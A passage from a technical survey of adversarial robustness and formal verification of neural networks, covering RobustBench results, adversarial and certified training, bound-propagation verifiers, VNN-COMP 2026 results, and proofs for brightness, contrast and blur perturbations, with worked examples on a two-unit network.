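| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 94.78 | 0.00 |
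| ImageNet | 4/255 | Swin-L, trained with a method called MIMIR | 78.62 | 59.68 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.52 | 0.00 |

The runner-up on ImageNet scores 59.56 per cent, only six images in 5,000 behind the leader. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) noted in July that the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024.

To limit gradient masking, Croce and colleagues accept only defences that generally have non-zero gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimisation loop when classifying. These rules do not exclude every misleading defence. MeanSparse, an add-on for networks that have already had robust training, suppresses small variations in a network's internal values. RobustBench therefore also lists the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved, which for MeanSparse on CIFAR-10 comes from APGD with BPDA:

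| Dataset | Original network | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |
| ImageNet | 59.56 | 62.12 | 58.92 |

MeanSparse appears to add between 1.6 and 2.6 points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but it makes all three networks slightly less robust under the strongest known attack. Bunzel still ranks MeanSparse first on every dataset because that ranking uses only AutoAttack.

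### Does a fixed set of attacks age?

When a test is fixed, designers can end up building defences that pass it without being robust, and AutoAttack is now six years old. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is only an upper limit on the share of images that are locally robust, so a better attack can lower a network's score but not raise it.

*Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, from 2025, reports higher success rates than AutoAttack on 105 robust models, with 38 times less computation for running the networks and 16 times less for gradients. But AutoAttack may miss few violations on networks with ordinary adversarial training. For the leading CIFAR-100 network, the best later attack listed on RobustBench lowered robust accuracy from 42.67 to 42.66 per cent, a difference of one image in 10,000. AutoAttack's fixed set of attacks seems to become outdated fastest for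 defences with unusual components, such as MeanSparse.

Evidence of robustness from failed attacks can become outdated sooner when the limit on the attacker has been studied less. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) lets an attacker change any 50 pixels of a 224 × 224 image by any amount. It shows six images on which its new attack succeeds and two established attacks fail. Six selected images reveal little about average performance, but the model was not robust on any of them, even though the established attacks had failed.

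RobustBench treats AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary and invites researchers to submit better attacks. AI agents may make adaptive attacks easier to build. In a 2025 benchmark described by Talluri, one agent succeeded on 75 per cent of simplified, competition-style tasks but only 13 per cent of tasks that used real defence code. A stronger model reached 21 per cent on the real code. Agents have improved greatly since then, so current ones would probably score higher.

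### Training on the attacks

Attacks are also part of the main method for making networks robust. Adversarial training chooses the network's weights θ to solve

min over θ of the average, over training examples (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The attack searches for the inner maximum, and training searches for the outer minimum. Finding the exact maximum is too slow, so training runs a few steps of PGD on each batch of images and then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images.

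The example network shows the back-and-forth. Multiply the score of class B by a weight c, which starts at 1, and train on (1, 0.5) with ε = 0.6:

1. FGSM finds (1, −0.1), where the margin is −0.2. Lowering c to 0.8 raises the margin there to 0.02.
2. The gradient now depends on x1 as well, and FGSM finds (0.4, −0.1), where the margin is −0.1. Lowering c to 0.5 raises it to 0.05.
3. FGSM returns to (0.4, −0.1) and fails. This is now the lowest margin in the ball, so the property holds.

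But making the network more robust can also make it less accurate. Suppose (1, −0.25) belongs to class B. The original network classifies it correctly, with scores of 0.75 for A and 1.25 for B. With c = 0.5, B's score falls to 0.625, so the network misclassifies the point as A.

Real networks show a similar loss of accuracy. In experiments by Casadio and colleagues, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 88.2 to 85.1 per cent on images of clothes and from 92.4 to 83.5 per cent on traffic signs. Bunzel compares robust networks with published results for ordinary networks of the same design, and finds an average loss of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These averages are only a rough guide to the effect of adversarial training itself, since the networks also differ in training data and other details.

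Training on random points from the ball takes less computation but is much less effective. Casadio and colleagues' small networks did worse under attack when trained this way than with ordinary training. An 18-layer network benefited from it, but less than from the other methods.

Adversarial training also does not protect against every other kind of change. It helps on average across all corruption types, but not against each one. When Croce and colleagues tested networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest artificial fog, an ordinary network classified 74.4 per cent correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified between 22.0 and 38.8 per cent correctly.

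The min-max formula also has a weakness when there are more than two classes, because the input with the highest loss need not be misclassified. Suppose the correct class has a probability of 0.40 at one point in the ball and the others have 0.35 and 0.25. At another point, the correct class has 0.45 and a wrong class has 0.55. The loss is higher at the first point, so an attack that maximises the loss selects it and misses the misclassified second point. An attack that minimises the margin would select the second point. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, argues for treating adversarial training as a non-zero-sum game, in which the attacker's goal need not be the exact opposite of the trainer's.

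### Neuron coverage

Software engineers often judge a set of tests by how much of a program's code it runs. Neuron coverage applies this idea to networks by measuring the share of units that at least one test input activates. In the example network, the input (1, 0.5) activates both units, so coverage is 100 per cent after one test, even though the robustness property at ε = 0.6 is false.

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) examined 100 networks trained on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10. They compared each network's coverage on the standard test images with its CLEVER score, an estimate of how far an input can move before the class might change. The rank correlations were between −0.16 and −0.29, so networks with higher coverage were, if anything, slightly less robust. Retraining on adversarial examples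 that raised coverage did not reliably improve robustness.

Results varied between network designs, and the CLEVER score only estimates robustness. Still, Dong and colleagues plausibly suggest that the link between coverage and robustness is weak because a few inputs are often enough to reach high coverage. A unit counts as covered once any test activates it, but a counterexample may require a particular combination of values across many units.

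## Proving local robustness

A verifier can prove local robustness by calculating a lower bound on the margin over the whole epsilon-ball, without checking the infinitely many inputs one by one. If the bound is positive, the network predicts the expected class throughout the ball and the property holds. If the bound is zero or negative, the property may still hold, because the true minimum margin may be higher than the bound.

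Verification methods differ in how close they can get to the critical radius and how much computation they need. For the example network at (1, 0.5), the critical radius is 0.5.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation, the cheapest method, tracks the lowest and highest possible value of each number in the network. With ε = 0.4 it goes as follows:

1. The input x1 lies between 0.6 and 1.4, and x2 between 0.1 and 0.9.
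2. The difference x1 − x2 lies between 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 and 1.4 − 0.1 = 1.3. The sum x1 + x2 lies between 0.7 and 2.3.
3. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so h1 lies between 0 and 1.3, and h2 between 0.7 and 2.3.
4. The margin m = h2 − h1 is therefore at least 0.7 − 1.3 = −0.6.

This does not prove robustness, even though the true minimum is 0.2. The error arises in the last step, which combines h2 = 0.7 with h1 = 1.3. No input produces both values, because they require x1 to be 0.6 and 1.4 respectively, but the intervals do not capture the units' shared inputs. For this network, the interval bound is 1 − 4ε, which is positive only when ε is below 0.25, half the critical radius. In a deep network, the same kind of error recurs at every layer.

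### Linear bounds

A better method keeps a formula for each unit instead of a range. At ε = 0.4, x1 + x2 is never below 0.7, so the ReLU in h2 has no effect and h2 = x1 + x2 throughout the ball. The other unit is harder because z = x1 − x2 runs from −0.3 to 1.3, and ReLU bends at zero. Over this range, however, the bent graph never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends, (−0.3, 0) and (1.3, 1.3). This gives

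h1 ≤ 1.3 · (z + 0.3) / 1.6 = 0.8125·z + 0.24375

Substituting x1 − x2 for z gives a bound on the margin:

m ≥ (x1 + x2) − 0.8125·(x1 − x2) − 0.24375 = 0.1875·x1 + 1.8125·x2 − 0.24375

Both coefficients are positive, so the right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are at their minimum values, x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.1, where it equals 0.1125 + 0.18125 − 0.24375 = 0.05. This proves that the margin is positive everywhere in the ball.

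The improvement comes from the x1 terms, which now mostly cancel. CROWN, the method behind several leading verifiers, does the same for networks with many layers. It puts a straight line above and below each activation function, then substitutes backwards from the margin, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. The signs of the coefficients then determine which corner of the ball gives the lowest value. To draw the lines, CROWN needs a range for every hidden unit, which it can get by applying the same procedure to the earlier layers.

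Any line α·z with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on a ReLU, and the best α depends on what we want to bound. An upper bound on the example network's margin at ε = 0.4 requires a lower bound on h1. With α = 0, the margin is at most x1 + x2, which can reach 2.3. With α = 1, it is at most 2·x2, which can reach only 1.8, the true maximum. The competition report by Ladner and colleagues describes α-CROWN, which searches for good slopes by following the gradient of the bound.

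Zonotopes are another way to keep track of shared inputs. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) defines a zonotope by writing each quantity as a constant plus multiples of shared variables, each with a limited range. In the example, x1 = 1 + 0.4·e1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.4·e2, where e1 and e2 lie between −1 and 1. Layers that only multiply and add transform these formulas exactly. For the other layers, the verifier CORA uses a linear approximation and adds an interval to cover its error, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains. The graph of h1 lies between the line 0.8125·z and the parallel line 0.24375 above it, so a new variable e3 covers the gap:

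h1 = 0.8125·(x1 − x2) + 0.122 + 0.122·e3

m = 0.972 + 0.075·e1 + 0.725·e2 − 0.122·e3

The lowest value is 0.972 − 0.075 − 0.725 − 0.122 = 0.05, the same as before. The two methods can differ in deeper networks, because CROWN may give its upper and lower lines different slopes.

### Splitting the ball

At ε = 0.45 the linear bound fails to prove robustness. z runs from −0.4 to 1.4, and the upper line is h1 ≤ (1.4/1.8)·(z + 0.4). The margin is at least (2·x1 + 16·x2 − 2.8)/9. At the lowest corner, (0.55, 0.05), this bound is (1.1 + 0.8 − 2.8)/9 = −0.1.

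The remedy is to remove the bend by splitting the ball on the sign of x1 − x2, as in the earlier proof by hand at 0.4:

- **Where x1 ≥ x2,** m = 2·x2, which is at least 0.1.
- **Where x1 < x2,** m = x1 + x2, which is at least 0.55 + 0.05 = 0.6.

The margin is positive in both parts, which proves the property at 0.45. The same split works for every ε below 0.5.

The figure of 0.6 is lower than necessary because it comes from the corner (0.55, 0.05), where x1 is larger than x2, which is outside that part. β-CROWN builds the split condition into the bound. Since x1 − x2 is negative in that part, adding β·(x1 − x2) with a positive β lowers the expression, so m ≥ x1 + x2 + β·(x1 − x2). With β = 1, the right-hand side is 2·x1, which is at least 1.1, the exact limit for that part. The difference does not matter here, but in a large network a tighter bound can avoid thousands of further splits.

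These are the lower bounds on the margin for four sizes of ball:

| ε | Interval | Linear | Linear with one split | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | not needed | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.45 | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | −1.4 | −0.55 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Branch and bound turns this into a general procedure:

1. Calculate a lower bound on the margin over the current region.
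2. If the bound is positive, the region is finished.
3. Otherwise, run the network on a promising input from the region, such as the one where the bound is lowest. If the network fails there, report a counterexample and stop.
4. If it does not fail, split the region in two and repeat the procedure for each part.

At ε = 0.6, the part where x1 ≥ x2 has a bound of −0.2. The network's margin at (1, −0.1) is also −0.2, so the procedure ends with a counterexample.

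The verifier's choice of what to split affects how many splits the proof needs. At ε = 0.45, it could instead split the range of an input in half. Splitting x2 at 0.5 completes the proof with no further splits. Splitting x1 at 1 leaves one half with a linear bound of about −0.03, so that half must be split again. Splitting inputs works well when there are few of them, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, therefore splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

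### Exact encodings

Verifiers can also translate the whole verification problem into constraints and give them to a general-purpose solver. Albarghouthi calls this constraint-based verification, as opposed to abstraction-based methods, which use representations such as intervals and zonotopes.

A mixed-integer encoding adds a variable for each ReLU that must be exactly 0 or 1. At ε = 0.45 the constraints on h1 are:

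h1 ≥ 0

h1 ≥ x1 − x2

h1 ≤ 1.4·a

h1 ≤ x1 − x2 + 0.4·(1 − a)

The constraints force h1 to equal x1 − x2 if a = 1 and to be zero if a = 0. A solver that minimises h2 − h1 under these constraints returns 0.1, the true minimum. If a could take any value between 0 and 1, the answer would be −0.1, the same as the earlier linear bound. Mixed-integer solvers typically start from this relaxed problem and then try a = 0 and a = 1 separately, so they also perform branch and bound.

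The constants 1.4 and 0.4 come from the range of x1 − x2. Narrower ranges make the relaxed problem tighter, which is a good reason to combine the two approaches. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes RefineZono, which uses mixed-integer programming for a network's early layers, a less computationally demanding linear solver for the next ones, and plain zonotopes for the rest. If the result is inconclusive, RefineZono puts the ranges it has found into a mixed-integer encoding of the complete problem. On a 150-unit network for handwritten digits, it was faster than an earlier mixed-integer verifier, with ε up to 0.03.

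Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combine logic with arithmetic. They can express h1 as a choice: either x1 − x2 ≥ 0 and h1 = x1 − x2, or x1 − x2 < 0 and h1 = 0. The solver looks for values that meet all the constraints and make the margin zero or less. A simple solver may have to try every combination of choices, up to 2ⁿ for n ReLUs.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) postpones most of these choices. It gives every ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and lets the pair temporarily break the ReLU rule. The algorithm repairs broken pairs one at a time, using an extended form of the simplex method for linear programs. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only when it needs to, and in the paper's experiments it could ignore many ReLUs altogether.

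Reluplex was applied to 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs, whereas earlier dedicated tools had handled a single hidden layer with 10 to 20 units. Some of the original queries took days and others never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools decided all 186 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query.

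### Soundness, completeness and cost

A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved. The interval and linear bounds above are sound because they never exceed the true minimum, but they are not complete, because they can fail to prove a true property no matter how long they run. Adding splits makes them complete for ReLU networks. Each ReLU has only two cases, and once the verifier has fixed the case for every ReLU, the network is linear and a linear program gives the exact answer. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe PyRAT as always sound, and as complete for ReLU networks.

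SobolBox, another competition entrant, is not sound. It samples the network, searches around the most extreme outputs, and reports a property as true if the outputs it has computed stay clear of a violation. Its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound". Like the failed attacks in the previous section, and unlike the proof at ε = 0.45, they don't rule out a counterexample.

Complete verification takes a lot of computation. Katz and colleagues show that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and nobody knows of one.

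A standard NP-complete problem called 3-SAT shows where the difficulty comes from. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. A ReLU network can encode this as follows:

- Let the inputs p, q and r vary between 0 and 1, where 0 stands for false and 1 for true.
- For the clause above, use the unit ReLU(r − p − q). With inputs of 0 or 1, it equals 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.
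- Let the output y1 be 1 minus the sum of these units. It reaches 1 only if every clause is true.
- For each input, calculate ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1), which is zero at 0 and at 1 but positive in between. Let y2 be the sum of these values.

The formula has a solution exactly when some input gives y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0, so a verifier that could always decide quickly whether such an input exists would also solve 3-SAT quickly. This reduction needs only one hidden layer. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022) similarly shows that finding the exact minimum of a simple function with one layer of ReLUs is NP-hard when the inputs form a zonotope.

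Running the network once is enough to confirm a counterexample to local robustness, but proving that none exists may require a separate argument for each of a very large number of combinations of active and inactive ReLUs.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, but most queries are easier. In the 2026 competition, four tools decided all 100 formulas that had been encoded as networks, each with up to 100 variables. Verification time depends mainly on the number of unstable ReLUs, whose inputs can be either positive or negative within the ball. A network with 300 ReLUs has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, but if only 20 are unstable, at most about a million are possible. In the example network, neither unit is unstable below ε = 0.25, and only h1 is unstable at ε = 0.45. Larger balls make more units unstable, so a slight increase in ε can make an easily verified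 network infeasible to verify.

The number of unstable units also depends on how somebody has written the network down. We could replace h2 by

ReLU( ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5) − ReLU(1.5 − x1 − x2) + 1.5 )

which always has the same value. But at ε = 0.4 both of the inner ReLUs are unstable, while the original h2 was stable. Relusplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, makes test problems harder in this way without changing what the network computes. In the competition, α,β-CROWN decided all 120 queries in the Relusplitter benchmark, which mixes original and altered networks, while PyRAT decided 94.

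### VNN-COMP 2026

The yearly competition VNN-COMP runs verifiers on rented computers of equal cost. Each query, or instance, consists of a network, a property written in VNN-LIB and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points and a wrong answer loses 150. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 for it, and the other scores are scaled to match. The regular track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and Ladner and colleagues report these results, among others:

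| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total decided | Wrong or unsupported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 1 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 0 | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 0 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 94 | 1,725.5 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 14 | 665.3 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the linear bounds and splits described above and runs them on a graphics processor (GPU). It decided 94 per cent of the instances. Almost a third of these came from one benchmark of sentence classifiers with 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters, where it decided every instance. Without that benchmark, it decided 91 per cent.

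Konstantin Kaulen wrote SuperSimple as a basic baseline. It runs PGD to look for counterexamples, tries linear bounds without any splits, and then stops. It found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27 per cent as many proofs, so most of the benefit of a sophisticated verifier is in finding more proofs. The comparison is somewhat unfair to plain linear bounds because the designers of several image benchmarks had removed the instances that basic CROWN could prove, and because SuperSimple ran without a GPU.

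Vibecheck came second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak made it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent from Anthropic, mostly running the model Opus 4.8. It uses mainly known techniques, including zonotopes, mixed-integer programming, optimised slopes and a fast branch and bound for GPUs. Bak helps organise the competition and has worked for years on nnenum, an older verifier that came eleventh. The result therefore suggests that experts, though not necessarily beginners, can now build a competitive verifier with far less programming than before. The competition gives no bonus for finishing early, which makes speed less important.

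An ordinary user should expect somewhat weaker results than those in the table. The teams may tune their tools for each benchmark, and Ladner and colleagues aim to reduce this tuning in future competitions. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, though some of these leave out the instances that its basic method handles best.

### How large a network can be

The number of parameters is a poor guide to what verifiers can handle. These are α,β-CROWN's results on five benchmarks:

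| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG16, the largest network, was the only one on which the tool proved every property. There were only 18 properties, which allowed changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. When only a few randomly chosen pixels can change, most of the network's units remain stable, which leaves few units to split. These proofs show that a verifier can process an ImageNet network of this size, but not that VGG16 is robust under the perturbation limits usually set for attackers.

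The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet more than a third of their instances remained undecided. They have two or three layers, three attention heads per layer and a clean accuracy of only about 60 per cent. Their designers also replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with a simpler one. Each input value could change by at most 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit for CIFAR-10. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and straight lines fit such products less closely than they fit a ReLU. The selection of instances exaggerates the difficulty, because it excluded both those that a basic method could prove and those on which an attack succeeded.

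Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, while no other tool proved more than 123. Because the benchmark contains hardly any known counterexamples, it would probably not expose a verifier that wrongly classified every instance as robust. Until somebody checks the extra 77 proofs, they are weak evidence that ACT has solved the problem.

Memory also limits the size of the networks that can be verified. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, point out that standard implementations of interval and CROWN bounds must hold the network's weights and the coefficients of all the lines on one GPU. They divide this load among several GPUs with techniques used to train large models. This allows larger networks but does not make the bounds tighter.

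Verification of language models is at an earlier stage. The perturbations are usually small changes to the embeddings, the numbers that represent the words. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses zonotopes to check whether GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, keeps its next-word prediction. At ε = 0.002, the method certified 40 per cent of 50 samples.

These certificates are not strict proofs, because the method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor that was chosen through tests. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54 per cent of the samples, but some of the certificates were wrong. With a factor of 2, neither random sampling nor PGD found a wrong certificate in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model. This is useful evidence, but a failed search does not rule out wrong certificates. NeuralSAT's developers have also begun to design ZonoGPT, a method for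 large GPT models.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

Engineers can change the network instead of improving the verifier. Adversarial training lowers the loss on inputs that an attack finds. Certified training lowers the loss computed from a verifier's lower bound on the network's margin. Most versions use interval bounds because they take little compute, and training needs a new bound for every image at every step.

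The example network again has a weight c, initially 1, on the score of class B. At ε = 0.4 the interval bound on the margin is 0.7 − 1.3·c. Lowering c to 0.5 raises the bound from −0.6 to 0.05, so intervals alone prove the property. The original network was already robust at 0.4, so for this ball the change only makes the proof easier. As with adversarial training, the change also makes the network misclassify the class B input (1, −0.25), and this happens at any c low enough for the interval proof.

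Real networks also lose accuracy when trained on interval bounds, so newer methods use the bounds less strictly. MTL-IBP trains on a weighted average of the loss under an attack and the loss from interval bounds. Giving the interval loss a small weight makes the network more accurate but harder to verify, and a complete verifier then has to handle the inputs for which interval bounds are too loose to prove robustness.

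For a 2026 benchmark, Kaulen trained six convolutional networks with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier has proved local robustness:

| Dataset and ε | Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
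| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37 | 60.28 | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74 | 34.60 | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21 | 27.81 | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89 | 28.35 | 401 |

Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 (5 per cent) timed out. A timeout counts against certified accuracy, although the image may be locally robust. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is almost 6 points lower than the standard network's. If all the images that timed out were robust, the wide network's figure would be 74.6 per cent, while the standard network's could be at most 72.6 per cent. The results therefore show that the standard network is easier to verify, but not whether it is more robust.

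For the competition, Kaulen chose 60 of these tasks, including 18 that had timed out in his own runs. α,β-CROWN decided 38 of the 60 and Vibecheck decided 33. Without splitting, SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples but no proofs. Thus, even networks trained with verification in mind can require a lot of branch and bound to verify.

The accuracy lost by requiring a proof is clearest at ε = 8/255. The better of the certified networks has a clean accuracy of 57.2 per cent and a certified accuracy of 35.5, against 93.7 clean and 73.7 under AutoAttack for the RobustBench leader. A faster verifier could raise the 35.5 and a stronger attack could lower the 73.7, but neither would change the clean accuracies. An engineer who requires proofs at this ε therefore has to accept a classifier that misclassifies more than 40 per cent of clean images. Randomized smoothing, which adds noise to the input and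 takes a vote, avoids some of this loss but gives a statistical guarantee instead of a proof.

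## Proving robustness to natural perturbations

Most robustness proofs cover an epsilon-ball, but natural changes usually move an input outside it. If a change in lighting multiplies both inputs of the example network by a positive number k, (1, 0.5) becomes (k, 0.5k). As in the earlier fading tests, the network still outputs A, now with a margin of k. The l-infinity distance from the original input is |k − 1|, and the critical radius is 0.5. So when k is below 0.5 or above 1.5, the input is outside every ball that a verifier could certify.

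Enlarging the ball does not help, because including k = 0.25 requires a radius of 0.75, and that ball also contains (1, −0.25), which the network assigns to class B. A change in lighting moves x1 and x2 together, but a ball also includes points where they move independently. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2026) calls resistance to coordinated changes like those from lighting "structural robustness" and describes it as a significant gap in what verifiers can check.

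### The transformation as an extra layer

The usual remedy is to parameterize the change and add it as a layer in front of the network. The verifier then searches over these parameters instead of the pixels.

Suppose the change adds a brightness shift b to both inputs. The new layer takes b as its only input and outputs x1 = 1 + b and x2 = 0.5 + b. Because the layer is linear, a verifier can merge it with the sums inside the network's own units:

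x1 − x2 = 0.5

x1 + x2 = 1.5 + 2b

If b lies between −0.45 and 0.45, h1 is exactly 0.5 and h2 is between 0.6 and 2.4. Plain interval arithmetic therefore gives a lower bound of 0.1 on m, which is also the true minimum. Over the enclosing box, the ball with ε = 0.45, the interval bound was −0.8. The merging is essential because a verifier that first computed separate ranges for x1 and x2 would be bounding m over the whole box again.

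Splitting also takes little computation when there is only one parameter. For fading with k between 0.25 and 1, h1 runs from 0.125 to 0.5 and h2 from 0.375 to 1.5, so interval bounds show only that the margin is at least −0.125, which does not prove robustness. Splitting the range at k = 0.5 gives lower bounds on the margin of 0.125 and 0.25 for the two halves, which completes the proof.

Contrast works in a similar way. It stretches or shrinks each pixel's difference from a mean value μ by a factor c:

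x′ = μ + c·(x − μ)

With μ = 0.75, the example input becomes (0.75 + 0.25c, 0.75 − 0.25c). For c between 0.5 and 1.5, h2 is always 1.5 and h1 is at most 0.75, so the margin is at least 0.75. This layer is linear only because x is a fixed image. If the pixels could also vary, the layer would multiply two unknowns, which most verifiers cannot handle exactly.

A camera cannot record a pixel brighter than white. With b = 0.3, the extra layer turns a pixel of 0.9 into 1.2, but the camera would record 1. A proof that ignores this limit covers an image that cannot occur instead of the real one. Two more ReLUs per pixel fix this by computing ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1), which limits v to values between 0 and 1.

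### A runway classifier from Airbus

Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, applied these encodings to a prototype from Airbus. The network sorts small greyscale pictures, taken from taxiing aircraft, into "aircraft", "vehicle", "person" and "negative" (no object). It has about 8,000 ReLUs and classifies 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly, or 85.3 per cent. The team used Marabou to check three local properties around each of the 1,145 images:

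- **Noise:** every pixel may change separately by up to ε, with ε up to 0.2.
- **Brightness:** all pixels shift by the same b, with a limit β of up to 0.5.
- **Contrast:** the factor c lies within γ of 1, with γ from 0.1 to 0.9.

The brightness layer keeps the image as an input, so the team could also check noise and brightness together. Five noise limits and six brightness limits give 30 combinations per image, and one query could take up to 22,500 seconds. Because these properties are monotone, a proof for ε = 0.1 and β = 0.3 also covers all smaller limits, and a counterexample there also refutes the property for all larger ones. The team therefore ran only 13,231 Marabou queries, about 12 per image, and deduced the other 59 per cent of the results. For changes in contrast, a binary search over the nine limits saved 62 per cent of the queries.

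The classifier was considerably more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast, which affected it about equally. Elboher and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring because engineers can reduce camera noise but cannot control the weather or the time of day.

However, the direction of this result was guaranteed. A noise ball of radius 0.2 contains every brightness shift of up to 0.2, so a network can't be more robust to noise than to brightness at the same limit. The same holds for contrast, which moves a pixel by at most γ times its distance from the mean, so only the size of the gap is informative. The noise property also covers the worst pattern in the ball, which a camera sensor is very unlikely to produce by chance, so the result may overstate the danger of ordinary sensor noise.

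### Blur through parameterised kernels

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The grid of weights is called a kernel, and applying it across the whole image is a convolution. In *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, Brückner and Lomuscio (2025) let the weights depend on a strength z between 0, which leaves the image unchanged, and 1, which applies the full blur.

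For camera shake along a 45-degree diagonal, the 3 × 3 kernel gives the centre pixel a weight of 1 − 2z/3 and two diagonal neighbours a weight of z/3 each. If the pixel is 0.9 and the neighbours are 0.3 and 0.6, the result is

0.9·(1 − 2z/3) + (0.3 + 0.6)·z/3 = 0.9 − 0.3z

If the kernel is K(z) = A·z + B, every pixel of the perturbed image is a linear function of z. Convolving the original image I with A gives the weights of the extra layer, and convolving I with B gives its biases. An ordinary verifier can then check the network with this layer added.

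Brückner and Lomuscio tested a ResNet18 with 11.7 million parameters on 50 CIFAR-10 images that it classified correctly. The table gives the number of images proved robust for all strengths up to the limit:

| Kernel width | Strength up to | Box blur | Camera shake, 45° | Sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 32 | 40 | 46 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 10 | 17 | 40 |

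The verifier found a counterexample for each of the remaining images, so it decided all the queries. In the previous section, the best tool left 40 of 200 queries undecided on ResNets with at most about a third as many parameters. The difference comes mainly from the perturbation, because this kind of blur has only one number that can vary, while a CIFAR image has 3,072.

An earlier method by Mziou-Sallami and Adjed tried to cover all kernels of a given size at once. It let each pixel vary independently between the darkest and the brightest value in its neighbourhood. When Brückner and Lomuscio ran this method on four benchmarks, it proved no property, even with the smallest kernels, and nearly every query ended in a counterexample. Many of those counterexamples may not be blurred images, because the method does not require a single kernel to produce all the pixel values.

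Each run of the narrower method covers only one kind of blur at one angle, and the angle can greatly affect the result. On networks for handwritten digits, with the widest kernel at full strength, 36 of 45 properties held for shake at 90 degrees but only 13 for shake at 135 degrees. An intermediate strength mixes the sharp picture with the fully blurred one, whereas a gentler shake would leave a shorter streak, so an engineer has to repeat the proof with smaller kernels to cover weaker shakes.

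### Rotation and interpolation

Rotation has one parameter, the angle θ, but pixel values are not linear functions of it. Each pixel in the rotated image takes its value from a point in the original image. That point usually lies between four pixels, and bilinear interpolation averages their values according to their distance from the point. As θ grows, the point moves from one group of four pixels to the next, so the rotated pixel's value follows a curve with kinks.

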